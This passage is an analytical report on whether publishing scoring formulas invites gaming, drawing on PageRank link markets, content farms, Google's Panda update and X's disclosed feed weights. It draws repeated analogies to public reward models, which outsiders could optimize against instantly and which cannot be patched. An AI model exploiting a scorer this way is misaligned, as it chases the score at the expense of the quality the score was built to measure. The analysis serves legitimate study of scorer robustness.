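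PageRank relies on something a page's owner doesn't directly control, namely links from other pages. It treats each link as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from pages that score highly themselves. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, then

$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

Brin and Page usually set PageRank's damping factor, d, to 0.85. Every page gets a base score of 0.15 and passes on 85% of its total score, divided equally among the pages it links to.

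Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. If each page starts with a score of 1, the first round changes the scores to 1.00 for A, 0.58 for B and 1.43 for C. After enough rounds, using the new scores each time, they settle at 1.16, 0.64 and 1.19. (Brin and Page write that the scores add up to 1, but with the formula as printed they average 1.) B scores lowest because its only vote is half of A's.

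Now B's owner pays C's owner to add a link to B.

| Page | Score before | Score after B buys a link from C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.19 | 1.30 |

B's score rises by 55% even though nobody has edited B. A loses 40% of its score because C now divides its vote between two pages. C's score also rises, since B passes part of its higher score back. These changes give someone searching the web no new information about the quality of any of the three pages.

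### Why links acquired a price

Under the formula, a link passes on 0.85 times the score of the seller's page, divided by the number of links on that page. A link from a page that scores 10 and has 20 links passes on 0.425, the same as a link from a page that scores 1 and has two links. A buyer should therefore pay most for a link from a high-scoring page with few other links.

Website owners can also create votes themselves. A new page that nobody links to scores 0.15, and if it contains a single link, it passes about 0.13 to the page it links to. A hundred otherwise empty pages that link to the same page add 12.75 to its score, nearly ten times the highest score in the table. Search engineers call such a network a link farm.

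As a defense, Brin and Page had already suggested giving the starting score only to one page or a chosen group of pages. A new page with no links from elsewhere then has nothing to pass on. Google seems to have later adopted something similar. Notes in the US Department of Justice's exhibit *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), from its antitrust case against Google, describe PageRank as a signal of a page's distance from a known good source, which feeds into a broader quality score. If that is right, a version of PageRank was still useful 27 years after its publication.

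This defense does little against reputable sites that sell links. The law review article *You're Not from Around Here, Are You?* (Nilsson, 2012) describes how the American retailer J. C. Penney ranked first on Google for "bedding", "dresses", "area rugs" and many other searches for several months around a Christmas season. Someone had paid for thousands of links on hundreds of sites, many of them about unrelated subjects such as cameras or diamond drills. The retailer denied involvement. A few months later, just before Mother's Day, reporters found about 6,000 new links to four large flower sellers' sites. One seller rose from seventh to fourth place, which by one estimate brought it 40% to 75% more visitors a day. The flower sellers also denied wrongdoing.

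Google responded mainly with rules and penalties. Cutts (2013), in *A reminder about selling links that pass PageRank*, warned that a site selling such links could lose Google's trust, rank lower or disappear from the results. Sellers could avoid this by marking paid links "nofollow", an instruction in the page's code that keeps a link from passing PageRank. It was not always clear what the rules allowed. *Regulating the Information Gatekeepers*, an article in Communications of the ACM, notes that in February 2009 Google demoted its own Japanese subsidiary because it had paid for online reviews.

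The 1998 paper almost certainly influenced which signals outsiders tried to game, because people buy links for their PageRank only if they believe links affect ranking. The evidence that its publication increased the total amount of gaming is much weaker. Website owners were already gaming search engines before the paper appeared, and they might have discovered that links mattered anyway by comparing well-linked pages with others.

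### A score in the browser

In 2000, Google released a toolbar for Internet Explorer that could show a PageRank score from 0 to 10 for any page the user visited. This score was much coarser than the one Google used internally, and PageRank was only one of many signals, so a page with a lower score could still rank above one with a higher score. In *RIP Google PageRank score* (Search Engine Land, 2016), Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered search for two decades, blamed the toolbar score for much of the link trade. Most toolbar users probably never turned the score on, but search marketers became obsessed with it. Networks formed to sell links, and other marketers left links in blog comments and forums. Google responded by supporting the nofollow marking in 2005, but this didn't end the spam.

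The clearest case is SearchKing, an Oklahoma company that sold advertising on other people's sites. Pinsent Masons' *Google sued over page ranking system* explains that SearchKing's new advertising network used the toolbar's numbers to estimate what each site was worth, and charged accordingly. In InternetNews' *Search Engine Marketer, Ad Network Sues Google*, SearchKing's chief executive says the company's own number had been 7 since February 2001 but dropped to 4 within 30 days of the network's launch. SearchKing sued, and *Google's PageRanks protected by freedom of speech* reports that the court granted Google's motion to dismiss.

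SearchKing's prices are better evidence for an effect of disclosure than anything about the 1998 paper, because they depended on the PageRank scores shown in Google's toolbar. People could learn from the formula that links were valuable, but they needed the toolbar to see which sites to buy links from, since no outsider had the data to calculate PageRank for the whole web.

The visible score also gave Google a way to punish sellers. If buyers choose sites by score, Google can reduce a seller's income by lowering its displayed score, and Cutts listed this among the penalties. The owner of a downloadable reward model has no equivalent penalty because it can't change the scores that other people's copies produce.

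Link sellers didn't depend on the toolbar for long. Search Engine Roundtable's *Text Link Pricing Criteria* describes a proposal for pricing links that still included a site's PageRank but called it a poor measurement. The proposal also used the site's positions in search results and the number of other links on the page. In May 2006, a link broker released a price calculator. Search Engine Roundtable's *Text Link Ads Calculator* (2006) lists factors that buyers could get without Google's help, including a site's traffic rank, its popularity among linkers and the link's position on the page, and doesn't list the toolbar number.

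Google gradually stopped publishing PageRank scores. It removed PageRank data from its tools for website owners in 2009 and, according to Sullivan, seems never to have updated the toolbar's numbers after 2013. Schwartz's *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark* (2016) reported that the toolbar stopped showing scores on April 15, 2016. Google kept using PageRank internally, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google is killing off PageRank from its Toolbar* (2016).

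Google removed the toolbar scores too late to show how much the link market depended on them. By then, the scores were about three years out of date and few people still used the toolbar. Suddenly withdrawing an accurate, popular score would have been a fairly good test of what disclosure contributed. The toolbar may have helped to start the market, but Sullivan thought link traders had stopped relying on the scores long before the removal, and expected them to keep trading for as long as they knew that Google relied on links.

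### Content farms and the Panda update

Content farms produced huge numbers of cheap pages to match what people typed into search engines, although Google had never published a formula for matching pages to searches. The best known was Demand Media, an American company that owned the advice site eHow. According to its stock market filing, quoted in CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*, more than 10,000 freelancers produced an average of over 5,700 articles and videos a day in the second quarter of 2010, or about two million a year.

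Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2011 describes how the company chose subjects for its articles. Its software analyzed search queries and user behavior to estimate what people wanted to know, whether advertisers would value an article on it, and whether a freelancer could write one cheaply enough. The company commissioned articles whose predicted return exceeded a minimum. It collected some of the data from visits to its own sites and licensed search query records from other companies.

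Demand Media could run its business without knowing how Google weighted its signals, though knowing might have helped. It knew what people searched for and what advertisers paid, and it could learn from which of its pages attracted visitors. Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* reports that about 40% of page views on the company's sites came from search engines in the second quarter of 2010. Advertising arrangements with Google, where Demand Media was trying to rank well, supplied 26% of its revenue in the first half of that year, up from 18% in 2009.

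Some of Demand Media's articles filled real gaps, and the company said that human editors checked the facts. Others differed only in wording. Search Engine Land found three eHow articles on applying for a credit card online, two with identical titles and one with the same words in another order. The reordered title could match a slightly different search, but it gives a reader nothing new. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) was harsher, citing low pay, low quality and an article called "How to Calculate Age From Birthdate".

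In February 2011, Google changed its ranking to demote sites that copied others or added little value, a change it later called Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that the change noticeably altered results for 11.8% of searches. Google had also just released a browser extension that let people block sites from their own results. Google had not used data from the extension to design Panda, but the update affected 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most.

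The blocking data served as a kind of held-out scorer, although Google ran the comparison itself and people who install such an extension may not be typical. In April, Google (2011) reported that it had extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and was beginning to use the blocking data in its ranking "in some high-confidence situations", so the data were no longer fully held out. The more a search engine uses such data for ranking, the less it proves when the data and the ranking agree. In August, Google extended Panda to most other languages, where it noticeably changed 6% to 9% of searches (Google, *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011).

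It is less clear how badly Panda hurt Demand Media. The analytics firm Sistrix estimated that eHow's placement in search results fell 66% in April 2011, but Poynter's *Demand Media shares drop as it defends eHow decline* notes that Demand Media called this figure significantly overstated. AP (2011) reported that the company's first-quarter revenue rose 48% from a year earlier, to $79.5 million, while its share price had fallen nearly 30% after Google's announcement. The revenue figure isn't good evidence that the company was unharmed, because the quarter ended five weeks after Panda began and before the fall that Sistrix reported, and the total included revenue from a large domain registration business.

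Google could release Panda because it could change its ranking without anyone else's approval. Demand Media had listed such changes as a risk in its filing, and after Panda launched in February 2011, the company had to work out again what ranked well.

### Guidance for publishers and raters

Panda also led Google to disclose more. 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* describes a Google post that told website owners whose pages had dropped in the rankings what the system looked for and what they could correct. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) argues that search engine optimization can be constructive. For example, a site might replace industry jargon with words that ordinary people search for, which helps both its ranking and its readers.

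Google wrote the most detailed guidance for the people it pays to rate its search results, rather than for publishers. It has published these quality-rater guidelines in full since 2015. Raters are instructed to consider, among other things, who is responsible for a page and whether that person has the right expertise. Google maintains that a rating doesn't directly change the rated page's position. But according to the notes in the Department of Justice's exhibit, engineers fit most signals to data that include labels from human raters. The guidelines therefore resemble a developer's instructions to a reward model's annotators. They describe what earns a good label, but not what the system learned from the labels or how much weight it gives to each thing it learned.

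Search marketers read the guidelines as advice and began recommending author biographies and lists of credentials. A ranking system that uses only text may not distinguish a health site that hires a doctor to check its articles from one that invents a doctor. A rise in rank after such changes is weak evidence that following the guidelines helped, because a site that follows them usually changes many things at once and Google's ranking also keeps changing.

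Guidance may also help honest publishers more than spammers. *Regulating the Information Gatekeepers* argues that clearer guidelines would benefit everyone involved in search, since website owners often had to guess which techniques Google would punish. Spammers have less need to know this. The argument is plausible, but it rests on interviews and individual cases, not on a comparison of sites with and without the guidance.

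### Leaked names and missing thresholds

In January 2023, source code from Yandex appeared online, including a list of well over a thousand ranking factors. Internal documentation from Google became public in May 2024. Search marketers combed through both for signals they could influence. Yandex said the leaked code was out of date, and Google warned against drawing conclusions from the documents out of context.

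Source code can reveal how factors combine, at least in the version that leaked. The leaked Google documents revealed less, because they named components of the ranking system but left out the specific curves and thresholds used for its signals. A Department of Justice exhibit records Hyung-Jin Kim, a longtime Google ranking engineer, explaining that engineers pass the raw data for a signal through a curve, often an S-shaped one called a sigmoid, and choose the threshold at which it rises.

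A made-up signal shows how much this matters. Suppose a search engine counts a site's links from trusted sources, x, and converts the count into a value between 0 and 1:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(x-20)}}$$

Four more such links raise a site's value from 0.27 to 0.73 if it already has 18, but by less than 0.001 if it has only 2. An outsider who knows only that the signal exists can't tell which case applies to their site, and may spend money on links that barely raise its value.

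Kim also thought that rival search engines could easily recover the missing details if Google had to share its records of searches and clicks. Google was then resisting an order to give them such data. The reasoning also applies to other scorers. A large enough set of inputs and results can reveal more about a scorer than a list of its features does, so an owner who keeps the formula secret but answers unlimited requests for scores may disclose more than one who publishes the list.

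The leaks are useful as evidence because they happened on known dates, but a change in websites after May 2024 might have come from the spread of AI writing or from Google's own updates. A more convincing test would check whether websites changed the features named in the leaked documents faster than similar features that weren't named. Marketers' enthusiasm for the documents shows that they wanted the information, but not that using it improved their rankings.

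### A year of product reviews

Many searches for product reviews lead to affiliate pages, which earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. Their publishers have a reason to seek high rankings even if nobody tested the products. To find out how these pages affect search, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, monitored 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" on three search engines. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October 2022 until September 2023.

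They compared the results with those of ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages with a simple, publicly known formula based on the words on each page. They also examined ClueWeb22, the collection of popular web pages that ChatNoir searches. In the table, spam means sites made up of apparently generated product lists without real editorial content.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
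|---|---|---|
| Google (seen through Startpage) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | not measured |

On average, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive wording. ChatNoir's results contained less spam, although its formula is public. Hardly anyone earns money by ranking well on a research engine, so this doesn't show that the formula is more robust. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest the lack of financial incentive as one explanation, along with others, such as ChatNoir's smaller collection of pages and its weaker ability to find reviews. The comparison fits the idea that what depends on a score matters at least as much as whether outsiders know how it is calculated.

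Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often vanished from the results within two weeks of an update, and two updates in August and September 2022 removed several of them entirely. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages fell after those updates, and again after others in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained their positions. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that the search engines were in a constant struggle with spam, neither clearly winning nor losing. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start, and Bing cut the number of links on its most heavily linked pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023. But vocabulary became less varied on all three engines, which may mean that the text got worse.

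Bevendorff and colleagues saw Google's results only through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on, and studied one kind of search that attracts unusually commercial pages. The strong correlations between rank and page features are based on averages at each position, so they can't predict where any single page will rank. Repetitive wording is a rough proxy for poor quality, and the researchers didn't ask searchers whether the results had helped them. They also didn't control when the updates happened, so some of the changes may have had other causes.

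The results can't show what disclosure contributed either, since none of the three companies published its full ranking during that year. They do show that optimization can persist when companies keep their rankings largely secret and keep changing them. One would expect temporary gains if spammers learn each new ranking by watching which pages survive, much as the students in Goren and colleagues' competitions copied winning documents without knowing why they won.

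The monitoring ended in September 2023, before much of the growth in AI writing, which Bevendorff and colleagues expected to make the problem worse. In February 2025, Kim recalled that content farms had paid students 50 cents an article, and said that people still complained about the quality of pages and that AI was making it worse. But this is one engineer's impression and isn't comparable with repeated measurements of search results.

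### What interested parties say about secrecy

Google has long argued that it must keep parts of its ranking secret. In January 2026, while appealing a court order to share data with competitors, it submitted a statement by Elizabeth Reid, its head of search. As quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), Reid wrote that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity" and that anti-spam signals lose all their value once outsiders know them.

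Reid gave the example of spam scores, which the order covered and which Google assigns to each page in its index. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate websites and replace the content, and if the scores leaked, they could pick the sites that Google trusted most. The toolbar had similarly shown link buyers which sites were worth paying for. The danger in both cases is that outsiders can use a table of scores for real sites without understanding how Google calculated them.

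The broader claim, that a signal loses its value once outsiders know about it, is overstated, because PageRank was publicly known for most of Google's history and was still useful. Reid also had an interest in the outcome, since the same order would have helped Google's rivals. Her statement explains how disclosure could do harm but doesn't measure the harm.

Search marketers seem to agree with Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Most SEOs Think 100% Google Algorithm Transparency Would Lead To Worse Search* (2022) reports an informal Twitter poll from January 2022 in which about 80% of just over 400 respondents expected full transparency about ranking to make results worse. Respondents chose whether to take part, so they may not represent the profession, and they were predicting the effects of something none of them had seen. The question also didn't specify whether Google would publish a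 list of signals, their weights or a working copy of the ranker, and these options might have very different effects.

The respondents' interests are also hard to determine. *Regulating the Information Gatekeepers* notes that transparency would make search marketers' work easier, but that secrecy makes their expertise more valuable. Established consultants might therefore dislike transparency even if it improved search results. The answers alone don't show whether this interest influenced respondents or whether they simply knew how they and their competitors would use the information. If they knew, the poll deserves somewhat more weight.

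### Stakes, cheap content and trial and error

A rise in gaming after a disclosure doesn't prove that the disclosure caused it. Suppose a page that ranks well earns its owner $100, a freelancer charges $20 to write one, and a publisher who has to guess what ranks succeeds with one page in ten. Each page then loses $10 on average. Three different changes would make the business profitable.

| Change | Chance of ranking | Earnings if it ranks | Cost | Average profit per page |
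|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $100 | $20 | −$10 |
| Disclosure improves the guesses | 30% | $100 | $20 | $10 |
| Ranking becomes more valuable | 10% | $300 | $20 | $10 |
| Writing becomes cheap | 10% | $100 | $1 | $9 |

An observer who sees only the new pages can't tell which change produced them, because in the history of search all three changes happened within a few years of one another. Trial and error is a fourth possible cause. A publisher that makes a thousand pages can study the hundred that rank and improve its chances without any disclosure of the ranking signals. Demand Media had high stakes, cheap writers and plenty of its own data to learn from.

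Disclosing ranking signals still helps spammers when pages are cheap to write. If a page costs $1 and earns $100 when it ranks, and knowing the signals raises its chance of ranking from 10% to 30%, the average profit rises from $9 to $29. But spam was already profitable at $9 a page, so keeping the signals secret would have reduced spammers' income without driving them out of business.

The search record supports a fairly narrow conclusion about disclosure. The 1998 paper drew attention to links, and the toolbar made links easier to price and sell, but gaming in general began before either and continued against signals that Google kept secret. The record is a poor guide to how much less gaming there would have been if Google had published nothing.

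This history may also understate what outsiders could do with a public reward model. Google's toolbar displayed one signal as a whole number, and a website owner had to acquire links and wait for Google's next update to see any effect. A downloaded reward model gives an exact score for a draft immediately. Google could respond to each new technique with a penalty or a ranking change, as it did with Panda, while a downloaded reward model stays the same until its user replaces it.

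## What happened after X published how it ranks posts

Google kept the weights of its ranking signals secret, so website owners had to guess how much each signal mattered. X, formerly Twitter, published its weights in 2023 and again in August 2026. These weights help determine the order of posts in "For You", the feed users see when they open the app. Ranking high there brings attention and, for some creators, a share of X's revenue.

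Advice based on the weights began to spread on the day of the August release. The effect on posts is much harder to establish, because X was already punishing some kinds of gaming and has kept changing the formula since.

### A weighted sum of predicted reactions

For each reader and each post it might show them, X's model predicts how likely the reader is to react in various ways, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. If p_k is the predicted probability of reaction k and w_k is its weight, the post's score is

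$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the formula's probabilities, which predict what people will do, from its weights, which reflect how much X values each reaction. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the published code.

The table applies five of the August weights to one post and two readers, using invented probabilities. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists all five weights, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same values for likes, replies and copied links.

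| Reaction | Weight | Reader A: probability | Adds to score | Reader B: probability | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 0.4% | 0.020 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.05% | 0.010 |
| Click "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Report the post | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.002% | −0.005 |
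| Total | | | 0.092 | | −0.051 |

X then multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, and reduces them for posts by an author who already has one in the same feed. Finally, it moves similar posts apart.

Many people thought the weights applied to counts of likes and reports. Since 234 is 468 times 0.5, they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On August 14, the day after the release, X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts. According to Antipov's account of that note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to have any influence. In the table, the chance that reader A reports the post lowers the score by only about a tenth of what the chance of a like adds.

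Replies also add nothing directly to a post's score. If ten friends reply, the model may raise reader A's predicted chance of replying from 1% to 1.1%, which would add 0.005 to the score, rather than the 50 points the post would get if each reply added 5. According to X's comments in the code, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. Negative reactions count only from people who came across the post in their home feed, so a group that opens it from a chat to report it should have little effect.

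Real reactions to a post still affect its score because the model learns from them. Messing (2023) noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that fresh data on a post's reactions come to dominate the predictions about it. A creator can therefore game the score by provoking replies that lead the model to predict more replies.

This scorer differs from a reward model in two ways. It predicts what people will do with a post, which may have little to do with how good they think it is. It also gives a post a different score for every reader, so an outsider who runs the code can't calculate how a draft would rank in real feeds without knowing what those readers have done before.

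### What X released and what it held back

Twitter first published its feed code on March 31, 2023, without the weights it gave to actions such as likes, reposts and replies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter adjusted the weights often, stored them apart from the code and had to publish them separately. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a guide for creators, also lists 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with and −369 for a report.

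Messing wrote that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, twice what these numbers imply. Twitter had edited the file once before Narayanan wrote, which may explain the difference.

The 2023 release left out the trained models and the user data behind them, which Narayanan thought Twitter could not publish without violating its users' privacy. It also left out the code for training safety classifiers to detect most kinds of posts that violate Twitter's policies, because Twitter feared people would game the classifiers. Messing thought some of the released material might help scammers anyway, since label names like "HighCryptospamScore" give clues about what the systems detect.

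| Release | What X added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Feed code, with the weights in a separate file | Trained models, user data, most safety classifiers |
| January 2026 | A rewritten system in which a Grok-based model makes the predictions | Weights, training data, the trained model |
| May 2026 | A small trained model, a content-analysis service, code for placing ads | Exact weights and thresholds |
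| August 13, 2026 | Working weights, filters, spam scoring, the code that trains the production model | Records of real users |

X left the weights out of its January 2026 release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The May update included a program that outsiders could run. Machine Learning At Scale describes it as a single program that finds and ranks posts using the small model that X supplied. Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* (2026) reported that the exact weights were still missing.

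The August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company could run the ranker. X supplied synthetic data and smaller configurations of the model for experiments.

X published its weights, withheld them as a security risk, and published them again seven months later. It also released filtering and spam-scoring code of a kind it had held back in 2023. According to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*, Coleman's stated aim was to let people audit and criticize the ranking. That explains why X wanted to publish, but not why it no longer considered the weights too risky to reveal.

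X released a new tool, "Under the Hood", with the August code. It lets some users download a summary of the labels that X applied to their account or posts over the past month, including labels that limit who sees them. Honest users can use it to find out whether X has been hiding their posts. It also lets spammers check whether X has caught them, although a monthly total makes it hard to tell which post led X to label them.

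### Guides for creators

On the day of the August release, Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told creators that a shared link is worth 40 times as much as a like and that one report can destroy a post. The first claim is true only of the weights. For reader A in the table, likes contribute more than copied links because they are much more likely. The second is the misreading that X corrected the next day. Four days after the release, Hutchinson passed on Business Insider's advice to marketers, which still described the weights as points "per action". By the end of the month, Houghton (2026) had published a guide for musicians, *X Opens Algorithm*, which covered video, chains of replies and penalties for links.

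Guides of this kind didn't depend on the August weights. In January 2026, when X had withheld those weights, PiunikaWeb (2026) told creators that a reply they engage with counts as much as about 150 likes and that a profile click scores 12. Those numbers match the 2023 weights. Engadget described a thread from the same period that promised X would reward people who hold conversations, and that had more than 350,000 views. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that such authors "can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released".

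The guides show that creators want to know the formula, much as the leaks from Google and Yandex showed that search marketers do, but they don't show that the advice raised anyone's reach. Asking followers to reply with an emoji is gaming the score, but some of the advice may have improved the feed, since answering thoughtful replies probably makes for a better conversation.

The weight on copied links would allow a fairly good test of whether disclosure causes gaming. It was by far the largest positive weight on a familiar action, and nothing in the weights published in 2023 suggested it. If disclosure does cause gaming, requests to copy a link should have become much more common after August 13, while requests for likes, which have a small weight, should have changed little. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

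### A lower weight on replies

Li and Gao note that the weight on replies fell from 13.5 to 5.0 between 2023 and August 2026. The weight on likes was 0.5 both times, so an extra percentage point of predicted replies was worth 27 points of predicted likes in 2023 and 10 in August 2026. The change makes writing posts to attract replies less rewarding, and it fits Frankel and Kartik's advice to give less weight to features that people can easily manipulate.

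The cut to the reply weight is only weak evidence that X was responding to gaming. X published no working weights between the old value and the new one, so outsiders don't know when the cut happened. X had also replaced the model that makes the predictions. If the new model's reply probabilities are two or three times as high as the old one's, a weight of 5 would leave replies with about as much influence as before.

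Giving replies less weight also has a drawback if they carry information that likes don't. Li and Gao studied posts about the 2024 US election and rated each by the credibility of the sites it linked to. Among posts with the same total number of reactions, replies made up 46.4% of the reactions to high-credibility posts and 33.0% of those to low-credibility ones.

Li and Gao then rebuilt the 2023 ranking in a simulation and tried different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to others, and sometimes increased it. They attribute this to the score being a sum, since enough predicted likes can always make up for a lack of predicted replies. A gate that scales down a post's score when its predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold did reduce that relative exposure, without lowering overall engagement in the simulation.

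However, the simulated creators didn't respond to the new rule, or at least the main comparison is between scoring rules rather than ways of gaming them. If the gate were published, real creators would know exactly which reaction they had to provoke.

### Measures against engagement bait

Four weeks before the August release, X was acting against engagement bait, which is posts that ask for reactions for their own sake. On July 16, *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a new rule for creators who receive a share of X's revenue. Those who solicited reactions three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied, would lose the payments and might have their accounts suspended. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, credited the AI model Grok with better detection. X also reported finding 1.5 million copied posts in one payment period. In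 April, it had announced a system for identifying original creators.

X already had a problem with bait before the August weights, and its payments to creators were probably a large part of the cause. The July rule addressed that cause by taking away the money, without changing how X scored posts. A later measure against bait therefore can't be attributed to the August weights just because it came after them.

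Reports of what X did next rely mostly on users who read each update to the code. The most detailed report is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), a thread from early December by the user ThePeterMick, who read the code with help from the AI model Claude. Its claims are less certain than the August weights, which several outlets reported.

According to the thread, the weight on "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December, while the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Doubling every weight would double every score and leave the order of posts unchanged, so only the ratios between weights affect ranking. One "Not interested" counted as much as 86 likes in August and 79 in December, so the penalty shrank slightly relative to likes, although the thread presents it as growing. The first two increases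 in the "Not interested" penalty were exactly 10% each, which looks more like routine tuning than a reaction to a particular trick.

The thread also describes labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Grok applies the labels, and X says it doesn't count predicted replies when it ranks a post labeled as reply bait. If the post in the table had this label, its score for reader A would fall from 0.092 to 0.042. X added the labels on November 19 but left them switched off. By early December, it was looking them up for the top 200 candidates each time it built a feed. The public code doesn't include the last switch, which decides whether the labels change the ranking. ThePeterMick suspects that it is on.

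Removing credit in this way is more precise than cutting the weight on replies, because a post that starts a real discussion keeps all its credit. The method depends on Grok distinguishing such posts from reply bait, and creators will have a reason to look for phrasing that Grok misses.

According to the thread, X's code includes a check for "copy link bait", which is perhaps the thread's best hint that disclosure itself changed behavior. People have little reason to ask strangers to copy a link unless they know how much X rewards it. But the thread gives no date for the check, so X may have written it before anyone tried the trick.

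Publishing a countermeasure also reveals its limits. According to the thread, X's reply-spam labels now skip an account's answer to someone who replied to it first. This protects ordinary conversation, but spammers who read the thread could infer that two accounts replying to each other might escape the label.

### What the code let outsiders check

Soon after the 2023 release, Narayanan thought it was too early to know whether the code would make gaming easier. He argued that the risk was not a reason to oppose transparency in principle, because a platform can detect gaming and adjust its ranking to resist it. He added that this would be hard for Twitter, which had just let many of its engineers go.

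The argument depends on the owner being able to keep changing the scorer. X can do this, unlike the owner of a downloaded reward model. Its bait labels are the sort of response Narayanan had in mind.

Narayanan also doubted that the code explained much. He thought the weights were the most useful thing Twitter revealed, and that it could have published them without any code. For instance, they showed that negative feedback counted heavily, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they disliked. The code did reveal that Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. This didn't mean two to four times as many readers, because a score affects reach through a long chain of reactions that only Twitter could measure.

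Other researchers were harsher about the January 2026 version. Thickstun called it "redacted" and said it gave a pretense of transparency, because nobody could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, wanted to reproduce X's recommendations but lacked the trained model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, since bias in that data could persist whatever weights were chosen.

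Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version of the code that X released in September 2025, about 615,000 lines, to test how much an outsider could learn from it. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it, excluding anything the running system never used. They recorded a dead end wherever a decision depended on something X had not released.

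They found 13. The model that scores every post ran on a separate service outside the release. All 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero, which would give every post a score of zero, and X set the real values elsewhere. Grok labeled posts as "spam", "slop" or "low quality", but the release included neither its instructions nor definitions of these terms. The release also lacked the list that determined which posts counted as "evergreen" and could reach readers by additional routes.

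Some mechanisms had become less visible since 2023. The 2025 code no longer ran the explicit boosts for paying subscribers, but subscriber status was now an input to the hidden model. It might therefore still raise a post's score, by an amount nobody outside X could determine.

The audit also found 36 references to settings that looked like further gaps but belonged to old code the system no longer used. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that if they hadn't checked for this, they would have reported mechanisms X had abandoned. Some less careful readers had already made a similar mistake in 2023, when they claimed that Twitter was hiding posts about Ukraine. Messing found that the code they cited concerned Spaces, a feature for live audio. The release of the code had led to the rumor, but it also let anyone check it.

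X's releases were also out of date for long periods. In March 2023, Elon Musk, X's owner, said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantial updates to that collection of code in the following two and a half years. They didn't examine the separate code that X has published since January 2026, so the 13 gaps aren't findings about the August release, which does include working weights.

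Some of the gaps have a defensible purpose. Bekavac and Mayer accept that publishing every moderation rule would help coordinated groups evade them, but they object that outsiders can't judge whether security justifies a particular omission. They offer their list as a guide to what researchers could request under the EU's Digital Services Act.

X's 2023 release was more useful to creators guessing what to post than to auditors trying to find out what the algorithm did. Creators can act on a list of weights, even if it is old or they misunderstand it. An auditor who wants to know why the feed favored certain posts also needs the model, its data and the settings in use.

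### Community Notes

X has another public scorer, which was designed to resist manipulation. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

The core of the rule predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

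$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user rates, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of opinion. The scale comes from past ratings, not from people's stated politics. The term f_u f_n accounts for support that comes from shared opinion. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, and the basic threshold for showing a note is about 0.40.

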